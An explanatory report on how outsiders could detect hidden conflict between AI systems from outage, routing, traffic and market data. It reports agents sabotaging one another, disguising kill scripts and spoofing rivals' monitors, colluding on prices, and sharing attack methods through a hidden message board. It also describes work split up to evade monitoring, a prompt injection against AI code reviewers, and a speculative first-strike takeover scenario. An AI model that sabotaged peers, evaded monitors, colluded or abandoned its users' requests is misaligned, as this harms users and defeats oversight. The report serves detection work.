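# Detecting hidden conflict between AI systems from network, market and infrastructure data

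## What hidden conflict between AI systems means and what outsiders can see

A hidden conflict between AI systems is one in which two or more systems act to damage, block or displace one another and people have not recognised it. The systems might delete each other's files, take over each other's computers or cut off each other's electricity. Outsiders would probably not see the conflict itself, but they might see side effects such as a cloud service outage, a jump in traffic between two data centres, a share price movement with no news behind it, or a rise in the cost of renting computing power. All of these also have ordinary causes, which is most of what makes hidden conflict hard to detect.

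To be in conflict, AI systems must direct their actions at one another, though this requires no hostility in the human sense. A program that keeps killing a rival's processes to have a server to itself meets this condition, but two delivery programs that happen to send too many vans down one street do not. The conflict is hidden if people don't know about it, which can happen because the systems conceal it or merely because nobody reads the logs. A conflict stops being hidden once someone confirms it, so any cases on record would be conflicts that went unrecognised for a while.

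### Four things that look like it

The most common look-alike for hidden conflict is probably accidental interference between programs. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes how this arises when programs interact without their makers having planned for it. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers each used a program to price the same book. One program set its price at 0.9963 times the rival's, presumably to be the cheapest. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the rival's, perhaps because the seller had no copy and meant to buy the cheaper one if an order came in. The cycle repeated daily, so the price rose by about 26.6% a day (0.9963 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.266). At that rate, a $100 book would pass $20 million in 52 days, and the real book's price reached $23,698,655.93.

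Someone who had only the two price series would have found a two-sided pattern, in which each party's actions make the other's more likely, as in attack and reply. Yet neither seller was trying to harm the other. A conflict should produce a two-sided pattern, but programs that aren't designed to harm each other can produce one too.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, have accidents of this kind too. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents shared a job queue with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A network engineer could easily mistake this for a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a service until it stops working. Shapira's *Agents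 of Chaos* also reports denial-of-service conditions and uncontrolled resource use in a two-week study where twenty researchers interacted with AI agents in a live laboratory.

Secret cooperation between AIs is hidden, but it isn't conflict. Anthropic also ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by using the public listings. An outsider would see suspiciously stable prices rather than a price war. Hidden messages are harder to classify, because unexplained traffic between AI systems is at least as consistent with cooperation as with conflict.

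In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, another developer, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how the agents built a hidden message board out of filenames in an internal software store. They shared methods of attack there, and some cited their peers' actions as a reason to carry on. The incident combined secret cooperation with a third look-alike of conflict, one AI breaking into a passive victim, since Anderson describes no AI system on Hugging Face's side striking back.

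An attack directed by people can look much the same to its victim as one that AI systems started themselves, because network data alone will seldom show who gave the order. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used its model Claude for espionage. The group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces and pass them to other copies of Claude. This got the work past Anthropic's monitoring. The victims' logs might well show many coordinated agents, but people had chosen the targets. If two governments each ordered an AI system to attack the other's, the systems would be fighting, and the people who gave the orders would know it.

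### The predictions of "The Silent War"

"The Silent War" is one of the few attempts to describe what people would notice during a hidden conflict between AI systems. A pseudonymous writer, A. Nobody, posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

The argument is that an AGI with almost any goal is safer without rivals that could interfere. Each AGI can expect the others to reason the same way, so the safest course is to strike first. The attacker secretly maps its rival's processors, network links and backups, waits until it can reach all of them, and destroys them in a single attack that may last seconds. It then makes the result look like a technical failure. Researchers investigate, find no cause and start again. On this account, people would first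 see advanced AI projects failing without explanation.

A. Nobody adds some further signs:

- unexplained shifts in the world's computing use, including heavy use of GPUs (the chips that run most AI), and spikes in demand on power grids
- collateral damage, such as infrastructure failures and strange glitches in public services that rely on AI
- a gradual breakdown of AI research, as one project after another collapses

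A. Nobody would tell an attack from an ordinary failure by looking for damage to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that suggests a deliberate takedown.

This is speculation. A. Nobody places the essay "very firmly in the realms of speculation" and offers no recorded failure or measurement in support, yet ends by calling such a war a near certainty. The predictions also pull against each other. A strike that lasts seconds and leaves no trace would not cause long spikes in power demand. If the signs appear at all, they would have to come from slower work: the preparation, a strike that half fails, or the long hunt for surviving copies that A. Nobody allows for. Mapping a rival's systems means intruding on them, and a defender may catch an intruder. Destroying offline backups means that something happens in a building. (A. Nobody's reply is that a capable enough attacker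 would hide all of this, which would make the absence of signs worthless as evidence.)

The main prediction has a more basic weakness. AI projects may fail together because of a common cause, such as a faulty update that disturbs several systems at once. Copies of the same model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on a programming project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Even without an attacker, one should expect roughly this kind of clustered failure among systems that share a model or a supplier. A cluster would be more interesting if the failures exceeded the usual rate and hit systems that have little in common except that they compete.

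None of the three real incidents that Anderson reviews in an article dated 26 August 2026 was a fight between AI systems. Two reports from Anthropic come closer. The first describes an experiment in which agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged one another. Anthropic writes that behaviour in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, but gives no details of that behaviour. The second is a passage that readers quoted from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Because of a faulty set-up, Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems were sometimes started in the same directory, with shared files and usage limits. Many of them killed the agents they shared resources with and used disguised process names and decoys to try to avoid being killed themselves. Some wrongly attributed the killings to a keyword filter and so did not know they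 had opponents.

That was a real but small fight among copies of one model inside one developer's systems. The passage mentions no effect that an outsider could have noticed. Neither report confirms a case like the one A. Nobody describes, in which separately run AI systems fight covertly and the side effects reach the public.

### Who can see what

The public sees the least. Anyone can read news of outages, companies' status pages, published share prices and the list prices of cloud computing. With modest equipment, anyone can also measure the electricity grid's frequency at a wall socket. These sources show that something happened and roughly when, but rarely which program acted.

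Network operators can see which addresses exchange traffic, how much and when, but encryption usually hides the content. Cloud operators can also see each customer's use of processors, storage and power, but they do not ordinarily look at what a customer's program is for. A cloud operator might therefore notice two customers' machines exchanging bursts of traffic without knowing that both were running AI agents.

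Exchanges keep more detailed records than the public sees, covering cancelled orders as well as completed trades and identifying the firm behind each order. Financial regulators can demand these records from several exchanges and combine them. Grid and telecoms regulators can require incident reports. Regulators get much of this information only after the event, and an order book records what a trading program did but not why.

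The most revealing evidence is a model's instructions, written reasoning and commands. AI developers have this only for their own models, and see it only if they look. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, and in three incidents broke into real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the AI break-ins of 2026 had different causes, but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

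In a conflict between two companies' systems, each developer would see only its own system's side, and the network operator would see where and when messages were sent but not their contents. Chiodo and Müller argue that even those who deploy a program often cannot find out what else is running around it, because no comprehensive register of such systems exists. The number of possible encounters also grows much faster than the number of systems. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n systems, so ten systems form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

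### The vocabulary of detection

Telemetry means the measurements that systems record as they run, such as traffic volumes, error logs or trades. For example, a household's smart electricity meter records how much power the house uses every half hour, but not whether the oven or the heating used it.

The baseline is the normal level of a measurement together with its normal variation. The variation matters because the average alone doesn't show which values are unusual. If a commute normally takes 25 to 40 minutes, a 38-minute drive needs no explanation, but a 90-minute drive does.

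The base rate of a cause is how often it produces a given kind of event, judged before looking at the evidence in a particular case. When a car won't start on a cold morning, the owner suspects the battery rather than sabotage, because batteries often fail and sabotage is rare. Hidden conflict between AI systems, like sabotage, is a less likely explanation than ordinary failure, but nobody knows its base rate even roughly.

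The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Suppose a street is wet on 95 of 100 mornings after overnight rain and on 5 of 100 mornings after a dry night, when someone has washed it. A wet street is then 19 times as probable after rain as after a dry night, so the likelihood ratio is 19. The probability that it rained also depends on how often it rains. In a desert town where it rains one night in a thousand, a wet street still most likely means that someone has washed it. Similarly, an outage may be just what a conflict between AI systems would produce, but if such conflicts are rare, the cause is still very probably a faulty software update.

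A false alarm is an alert raised when there is no hidden conflict, like a smoke detector set off by burnt toast. A less sensitive detector gives fewer false alarms but may miss a real conflict.

### From indicators to an alarm

An indicator is a sign, named in advance, that people would expect to see if a hidden conflict were under way. An indication is an observation that matches an indicator. One indicator is that two rival AI services fail alternately, each soon after a burst of traffic from the other. A log showing that two particular services did so last Tuesday would be an indication.

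The distinction comes from intelligence work. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy group, applies it to AI systems that escape their operators' control and adds a scale of warning levels. It lists seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources. These mostly concern how a single system behaves towards the people in charge of it, and the developer often holds the evidence. The institute's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the framework to one model, using Anthropic's own account of it. Outsiders looking for a hidden conflict need indicators that show up in network traffic, power use, prices or outages.

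They also need to write those indicators down before looking at the data, because unusual readings are common. Someone who watches 1,000 measurements, each of which leaves its normal range one day in a hundred, will find about ten unusual readings every day. If they pick three of those afterwards, they can usually fit them to a story about conflict between AI systems.

Once observers have chosen their indicators, they set a baseline for each one over a period long enough to include holidays, product launches and storms. When a reading departs from its baseline, they test whether a common cause, accidental interference, a one-way attack or an attack ordered by people could explain it instead. For the alternating failures, they would check whether both services depend on the same supplier, and whether the traffic came before the failures or came afterwards from customers trying to reconnect.

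If the anomaly remains, they combine it with the other evidence, taking care not to count one power cut as three pieces of evidence because it also disturbed traffic and prices. Someone then has to decide whether to raise an alarm, based on how strong the evidence is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A false alarm might shut down a working service, and a missed conflict would continue.

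## What fights between automated systems have looked like from outside

Choosing indicators in advance requires some idea of how a fight between automated systems affects the machines around it. For a few such fights, transcripts, source code or defenders' logs show what the programs did. From these records, we can infer what someone without them would have noticed. Most of these fights took place on a single server or website, and none was between two companies' AI systems, so they are better evidence of the traces such fights leave than of how often they happen.

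### Three agents and one server

The closest thing to a fully documented fight is the sabotage experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. In each episode, the researchers started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held the backend of a web service, the part that users don't see, written in Python. Each agent had instructions to rewrite the backend in a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). At the start, no agent knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and watched each one for four hours.

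All the models quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and responded with sabotage. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted harmful code that looked like another agent's work. They also tried to fool one another's automated checks. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust server identify itself as the TypeScript one, so that the rival's monitoring program would mistake it for the rival's own server. An Opus 4.8 agent gave its kill script a bland name so that it would look like a system health monitor.

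Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- force, where one agent locked the others out
- passivity, where all but one agent refused to go on
- truce, where every agent agreed to a resolution
- no settlement within the four hours

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still going when time ran out.

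The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. The chart shows these runs as truces. The agents often apologised in commit messages (the notes that accompany changes to code), removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes they instead held a tournament, comparing how fast the program ran in each language. In one of these, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The other two agents conceded, abandoning what their users had asked for.

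A commentary on the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), warns against reading these shares as real-world rates, because the researchers assigned the contradictory tasks and granted the administrator rights that made lockouts possible. The two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. The warning seems right, since the experiment gives a good picture of how a fight proceeds once it has started but no estimate of how often fights occur. The unstaged fight among Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems shows, though, that a faulty set-up can be enough to start one.

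### What the server's operator would have seen

Anthropic describes what happened from the agents' side, so we have to infer how it looked from the server. Suppose an operator ran the fourth machine and had its ordinary logs of deployments, logins, processes and health checks, but none of the agents' transcripts.

The first sign would probably be repeated deployments that changed the live service from Python to Rust, then to Go, then back to Rust, perhaps within minutes. Customers would see the service repeatedly fail for a short time and come back with slightly different error messages or response times.

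The process list would show programs starting and then ending after similar lifetimes, because a looping kill script runs at regular intervals. A program that crashes by itself usually leaves an error message. When another program kills it, the log may hold only a termination signal. Linux also kills programs this way when memory runs out, but it normally records this in the system log, where an operator could check.

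Accounts would then start losing permissions, probably soon after their owners had deployed something. The health check might report the service as TypeScript while the running file was a Rust program. Of all these signs, that mismatch would be the hardest to explain as overload, though it could still be a label that someone copied from an old configuration file and forgot to change.

The fighting on the server would then stop. If one agent had won by force, its account would keep deploying and the others would be unable to log in. If the other agents had become passive, their accounts would still work but go unused. If the agents had reached a truce, the kill scripts would also disappear, and an operator who read the commit messages might find an apology and a fairly complete confession. Many of the agents didn't try to hide the fight from people once it was over, which is a weakness of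 the experiment as a model of hidden conflict.

An operator would most likely suspect that three teams had pointed their release software at the same server by mistake. In a real deployment the operator would be half right, because somebody would have issued contradictory instructions. A monitoring system that recorded the state of the service only once each evening would miss a fight that began and ended in two hours. The fights that never settled would leave the longest record, and those came mostly from the older models. If that pattern holds, outsiders would have less time to notice fights between more capable agents.

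Even the participants can misread a fight. In the unstaged one, some of the agents that wrongly blamed a keyword filter decided to write in what they called a "disguised vocabulary", which an observer could easily have taken for secret communication. Anthropic found the fight through automated monitoring that reads most of its internal traffic, rather than through an outage or a complaint. The monitoring found only one instance, and Anthropic ranks such fights as rarer than other misbehaviour that appeared in under 0.01% of monitored model outputs.

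### A scramble without an opponent

The job-queue experiment recorded 2.4 million requests, of which only about one in 20,500 succeeded. That total is far more dramatic than any figure reported from the turf war, but just ten programs, each sending 30 requests a second (108,000 an hour), would reach it in a little over two hours.

The agents flooding the queue weren't trying to stop one another. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* attributes the flood to every copy settling on the same strategy, which made sense for a single agent but was ruinous when they all used it. The queue's operator would see enormous demand and almost no completed work, but all the traffic would run from the agents to the queue, with no accounts locked and no processes killed. If one agent had dropped out, the rest would presumably have kept asking for slots. In the turf war, by contrast, the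 agents were sabotaging specific rivals and had no reason to continue once those rivals gave up.

A large volume of traffic is poor evidence of conflict, because ordinary software also produces it after an outage, when thousands of disconnected programs try to reconnect at once.

### Malware that evicts its rivals

Botnets, which are networks of devices controlled by malware, have fought each other for control of devices for years, largely unnoticed by the devices' owners. Mirai, which spread in 2016 through cameras and home routers that still had their factory passwords, killed competing malware on the devices it entered and shut down the remote-login services that rivals could use to get in. Hajime, another botnet from the same period, spread through similar devices and blocked several of the network ports (numbered entry points for traffic) that Mirai and its relatives used. Both were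 stored only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed them but left it open to whichever botnet found it first.

These programs followed fixed rules and needed no AI, but they are still the closest precedent for hidden conflict between AI systems, because the fight was hidden from most of the people it affected. When one program took over a camera from another, the camera would usually keep filming, and its owner might notice a slow connection or nothing at all.

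Someone scanning the internet would have a better chance of noticing the conflict, since a device that accepted remote logins on Monday might refuse them on Tuesday. A software update or new firewall can cause the same change on a single device, so a pattern across many devices is more informative, especially if devices of many makes close the same few ports while one botnet shrinks and another grows. Analysts could interpret such changes partly because Mirai's author had published its source code, which contains the routine for killing rival malware. They would have no comparable guide to a fight between unfamiliar AI systems.

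### Edits that looked like a fight

Wikipedia shows what can go wrong even when outsiders have nearly complete data. Anyone can look up every edit to an article, with its time and the account that made it. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) used these records to study Wikipedia's bots, programs that do repetitive editing. It counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page.

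Tsvetkova and colleagues studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over that period, compared with 3 for humans. The researchers noted that bots make far more edits than people do, and that a smaller share of bots' edits were reverts. But bots seemed more likely to return reverts. Among English pairs that had exchanged more than five reverts, 52% of bot pairs reverted each other at least somewhat evenly, compared with 42% of human pairs. The typical gap between one revert and the next was about a month. The researchers concluded that bots designed to be helpful could get stuck in unproductive fights that sometimes lasted for years, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

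Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the study with fuller data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another in seven language editions of Wikipedia up to the end of 2016.

Two bots fighting over an article should undo each other's edits fairly promptly, but the median revert in articles came 62 days after the edit it removed. On English Wikipedia the median was 138 days. The reverted bot also usually didn't revert back. In English articles, 228,198 of 244,793 reverts (93.2%) were the only one between that pair of bots on that page.

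The two studies seem to contradict each other about whether bots revert each other in return because they counted reverts differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues put all of a pair's reverts on one timeline, while Geiger and Halfaker counted them page by page. Suppose one bot corrects another's link in the article on Estonia, and a month later the second bot corrects the first one's link in the article on Niels Bohr. This is a back-and-forth exchange on the shared timeline but two unrelated corrections when counted by page. The page count is surely the better test of whether bots are fighting over what an article should contain.

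The studies also cover different periods, which somewhat weakens the point about timing. On English Wikipedia, the median delay before a revert was 26 days in 2008 and 299 days in 2016, partly because bots had begun removing links that other bots had added years before. The overall figure therefore makes reverts from the earlier study's period look slower than they were, though even 26 days is slow for a fight between programs.

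Over about 20 days in March 2013, a program called Addbot removed 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to English Wikipedia. These were links between articles in different languages, and they were redundant because a new central database, Wikidata, had taken over that job. The group that approves bots had given Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, permission to remove them. On a graph, the removals would still look like one program wiping out the work of dozens of others.

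Geiger and Halfaker found some genuine edit wars, and repeated reverts by the same two bots on the same page were a good sign of one. But no rule based on edit records alone could separate conflict from maintenance in every case, so they had to read the bots' edit summaries, check samples by hand and draw on years of experience with how Wikipedia works. The lesson for other systems is that one program undoing another's work is weak evidence of conflict, and a quick, repeated exchange over the same object is much stronger evidence.

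### An AI intruder meets AI defenders

In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and share code. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Some of its targets used AI models to screen what strangers submitted, so if that description was accurate, an AI was attacking projects defended by other AIs.

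The best account comes from one of the targets, the software monitoring company Datadog. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, gives a timeline to the second. At 5:26:25 UTC on 27 February, the intruder proposed a change to one of Datadog's public projects, with a command hidden in a filename. The project's automated build tried to run the command 17 seconds later, but the command failed. Datadog's AI code reviewer raised an alert at 5:26:58, about half a minute after the proposal and 16 seconds after the build had tried to run the command.

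Eighteen minutes later the intruder tried again, and this time the command worked. The intruder used this access to add a harmless change on a separate branch of the project. Datadog's general rules prevented it from altering the main code, and the build held no important secrets. About two hours after the first attempt, the account filed two reports on another Datadog project. Both told the Claude model that sorts incoming reports to ignore its instructions, and one also told it to relabel every open report. Claude identified the trick both times and continued sorting.

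Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, describes a similar encounter elsewhere. Sharma writes for StepSecurity, which sells protection against this kind of attack. The intruder replaced the file of standing instructions that a project's AI reviewer, also a Claude model, reads before starting work. The reviewer refused to follow the new instructions and posted a public warning. The intruder then submitted a subtler version, written to resemble ordinary review policy, and the reviewer refused that too.

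There was some back-and-forth, as the intruder revised its attempt after a refusal. But neither report describes the defenders acting against the intruder's own systems, so this was a one-way attack on AI systems that defended themselves. The attack also wasn't hidden, since the intruder's account marked its work with robot and lobster emojis and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. A person may well have been directing it.

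The case is useful mainly because outsiders could look for traces in build logs, which are often public for public projects on GitHub. Sharma found several steps that had taken far too long. One, in a Microsoft project, should have finished in milliseconds but paused for 2 minutes 38 seconds, and a quality check in another project ran for 5 minutes 37 seconds. A build that stopped to download and run the attacker's program would show such delays, but so would one with a slow connection. The attacker's command in the submitted code was stronger evidence.

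The disappearance of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, from GitHub was the most visible effect of the attack and the easiest to misread. Sharma correctly linked it to the attack but at first thought that Trivy's maintainers had probably made the project private while they responded. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, then disclosed that someone had used a stolen credential to make the project private, put an empty one in its place and delete years of releases.

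Published figures for the attack are also inconsistent. Sharma's report gives the number of successfully attacked targets, out of seven known, as at least four in one place, five in another and at least six in a third. Hamsen and colleagues, who used the account's activity log, counted 16 proposed changes, two reports and eight comments across nine projects. Sharma says Datadog deployed fixes within nine hours of the attack, but the company's own timeline shows eleven hours between the first malicious proposal and the merged fix. This uncertainty remains even though the logs were public and the attacker signed its work, so estimates of a concealed conflict would be far rougher.

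### Tactics and their traces

The table below lists the tactics from these cases, the trace each would leave, and innocent explanations for that trace. Except in the Wikipedia row, these explanations are inferences from how computer systems ordinarily behave.

| Tactic | Visible trace | Who could see it | Innocent process with the same trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a rival's version of a service | The live version flips back and forth, with short outages | The server's operator; customers see only the outages and changed behaviour | Two teams' release systems pointing at one server |
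| Disabling a rival's account | Failed logins soon after a change of permissions | The server's operator and the account's owner | A security clean-up or an expired password |
| Killing a rival's processes on a loop | Programs die and restart at regular intervals | The server's operator; a cloud provider might see processor use rise and fall | A faulty program that crashes each time it restarts, or a shortage of memory |
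| Making a service misreport what it is | The health check and the running program disagree | An operator who compares the two | An old label in a copied configuration file |
| Disguising a process | An unfamiliar program with a bland or random name | The server's operator | Build tools that generate temporary names |
| Flooding a shared queue (a scramble in the recorded case) | Requests vastly outnumber accepted jobs | The queue's operator; a network operator sees the traffic | Programs reconnecting after an outage |
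| Closing the way in behind an infection | A device stops accepting remote logins | Anyone who scans the internet | A software update or a new firewall |
| Undoing another program's work | Repeated reversals in the edit history | Anyone, if the history is public | Approved maintenance, as with Addbot |
| Planting instructions for an AI reviewer | Text in a submission that addresses the reviewer | Anyone, if the project is public | An authorised security test |
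| Running a hidden command during a build | A short step takes minutes | Anyone, if the build log is public | A slow download |
| Ending the fight by lockout or truce | Activity drops suddenly and one version remains | The server's operator | A finished job or a resolved fault |

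## Watching networks, cloud services and training clusters

The fights described in the previous section left their clearest traces in logs that only a server's operator could read. Outside observers have to rely on telemetry collected for other reasons, such as detecting when a country loses its Internet connection. Nobody can see all of the Internet's tens of thousands of separately run networks, so researchers combine several indirect methods.

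### How outsiders measure an outage

In active probing, a computer sends a short message to many Internet addresses every few minutes and records which ones reply. IODA (Internet Outage Detection and Analysis), a monitoring project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, looks for blocks of addresses that normally reply but have stopped. RIPE NCC, which allocates Internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, runs a network of small devices in volunteers' homes and offices that test connections from the user's end.

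Probing would catch an AI system that knocked a rival's whole network offline for an hour. It would miss most of the tactics in the previous section, because a server on which two agents are killing each other's programs still replies to probes. It would also miss a disruption that began and ended between two rounds of probing.

Routing announcements show whether the rest of the Internet has a path to a network. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on. RIPE NCC collects copies of the announcements, and researchers at CAIDA, an Internet measurement centre at the University of California San Diego, build tools to analyse them. If a network withdraws its announcements, traffic can no longer reach it. If another network announces the same addresses, it may receive traffic meant for the first. An AI system that cut off a rival or intercepted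 its traffic in these ways would leave a public record.

Two shutdowns in Iran show how much this record can miss. Belson (2026), in *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown*, reported that the address space Iranian networks announced under IPv6, the newer addressing system, fell by 98.5% late in the morning (UTC) of 8 January. Nearly five hours later, the country's traffic collapsed. In a later review, *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), Belson judged that the drop, which had looked like an early warning, probably hadn't caused the shutdown, since announcements under the older system, IPv4, stayed fairly steady. When Iran went offline again on 28 February, the routes hardly changed, but traffic fell to well under 1% of its earlier level. That fits reports that the authorities were filtering traffic, letting through only approved users and sites. An AI system that blocked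 its rival with a firewall would also leave the routes untouched.

A third method is to record what arrives at addresses that nobody uses. CAIDA runs a large collection of these, called a network telescope. Most of what reaches it comes from malware looking for machines to infect. Some comes from the victims of flood attacks, because the attacker puts random false return addresses on its messages and the victim replies to those addresses. A telescope covering one address in 256 would receive about 3,900 of every million such replies. The telescope can also reveal an outage, because a country with many infected computers produces steady unwanted traffic that stops when the country goes offline.

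A network telescope is suited to detecting conflicts like the one between Mirai and its rivals, in which malware searched the Internet at random for devices to take over. But an AI agent that already knew its rival's address and logged in with a stolen password would send nothing to the telescope.

Companies that carry a lot of traffic can count it. Cloudflare, which protects websites and delivers their pages, handles requests from almost every country and publishes traffic data through a service called Radar. It finds disruptions by looking for traffic that differs greatly from what it expects. This catches failures that leave machines and routes in place, but it misses traffic that never passes through Cloudflare, including most of what moves inside or between data centres.

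Traffic counts also give little idea of what caused a disruption. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) compared two internet blackouts in Tanzania, one ordered by the government during the October 2025 election and the other caused by a power failure in June 2026, and found the telemetry "nearly identical". When drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, Cloudflare's data showed a higher rate of failed connections, which a faulty update could also have produced, so Amazon had to explain what had happened.

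Even the direction of a change can mislead. On 5 May 2026, the registry for German web addresses began issuing invalid digital signatures during routine maintenance, and computers around the world stopped accepting addresses ending in .de. Queries about those addresses rose instead of falling, because computers could not store the failed answers and kept repeating their requests.

Regular timing isn't strong evidence of conflict either. The kill scripts described in the previous section strike at fixed intervals, but government shutdowns can also follow a schedule. In April 2026, Sudan's Internet went down ten times, each time from about 11:45 to 15:15 UTC, because the government was trying to stop students from cheating in exams.

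### What usually takes networks down

Cloudflare's *What Took the Internet Offline in Q3 2026* (2026) covers the disruptions that the company saw between July and September. Lagonsin's *Cloudflare records 49 global internet disruptions in Q3* (2026) gives the total as 49. Governments ordered 19 of the disruptions, power cuts caused 14 and natural disasters caused five. Iraq alone had 18 shutdowns connected with exams. In Honduras, a power failure at one building where networks interconnect affected at least 11 major providers and cut the country's web traffic by 63% for about three hours. Someone who saw only the list of affected providers might have suspected an attack on the whole industry.

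The European Union has better records, because telecoms companies there must report serious incidents to regulators. Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins (2025), in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024*, analysed 188 incidents for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

| Cause | Incidents in 2024 | Share in 2024 | Share in 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | 113 | 60% | 65% |
| Human error | 35 | 19% | 20% |
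| Natural phenomena | 25 | 13% | 10% |
| Malicious action | 15 | 8% | 6% |

Even the malicious incidents were often physical. In 2024, seven involved cut cables, three arson and three cable theft, though these may overlap. Of the 114 malicious incidents over the whole 13 years, nearly half were denial-of-service attacks, and only 2%, or two or three incidents, involved someone exploiting a software weakness. These figures cover only large incidents, so they provide little information about intrusions that don't interrupt a service.

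Hidden conflict between AI systems may be recorded as system failure rather than malicious action. If two AI agents kept replacing each other's version of a telecoms service and investigators didn't know this, they would probably record a faulty software change. Companies reported 29 incidents involving such changes in 2024. The 8% figure for malicious incidents is therefore an estimate of recognised attacks only.

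The share of outages that are never explained would be a more useful base rate, but these sources don't provide it. The four categories cover all 188 European incidents, but investigators may not have fully understood every incident they categorized. Belson's review of early 2026 includes unexplained disruptions at providers in Guinea and the United Kingdom. It also includes the loss of nearly all traffic in the Republic of the Congo for about 60 hours around a presidential election. Officials gave no explanation, but similar shutdowns during the 2016 and 2021 elections suggest that this was another. Cloudflare's reviews select notable, confirmed disruptions, so counting the unexplained ones would not give a reliable rate.

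The best-known figures on data centre outages come from the Uptime Institute, an American organisation that certifies data centres. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that power problems caused 45% of the most recent serious outages that operators described in a 2025 survey, down from 54% a year earlier. Only 96 operators answered that question, so part of the change may be chance. In a separate survey, 92% of respondents said that human error had contributed at least slightly to their serious outages. The institute also collected 122 publicly reported outages in 2025, but it rates the accuracy of public reports as poor.

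Donnellan and colleagues find that outages now result less often from a single broken part and more often from interactions between software, networks and outside suppliers, which makes the original cause harder to establish. The number of puzzling but innocent failures is therefore likely to grow, which would make hidden conflict harder to detect.

Hostile traffic is so common that its presence is very weak evidence of conflict between AI systems. Cloudflare (2026) reported stopping more than 8,200 denial-of-service attacks an hour in the third quarter of 2026. If two AI systems each attacked the other once a minute, they would add 120 attacks an hour, an increase of about 1.5%. To detect the conflict, an analyst would have to notice that the same two targets were being attacked in turn.

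### Two Amazon programs that undid each other's work

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had an outage in October 2025 that almost looked like a conflict between programs. It began with DNS, which translates names into machines' numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the company lost the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services depend on.

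A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive the database's traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put these plans into effect. They work independently so that if one fails, the others can carry on. On the night of 19 October, this happened:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
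2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor put one of the latest into effect.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was by now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one.
4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes very old plans, and deleted the plan that the first had just installed.

This removed every address for the database in AWS's Northern Virginia region. It also left every Enactor unable to install another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced it to DNS in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 that afternoon.

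Two Amazon programs had overwritten and deleted each other's work within moments, much as agents did in Anthropic's sabotage experiment. The clearest difference is that the Amazon programs didn't respond to each other. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the plan because it was old, and would presumably have deleted an equally old plan from any Enactor. In a conflict, the deletions would depend on which Enactor had made the plan. An investigator could test this by checking whether the second Enactor had ever spared its own old plans, or deleted new ones from the first.

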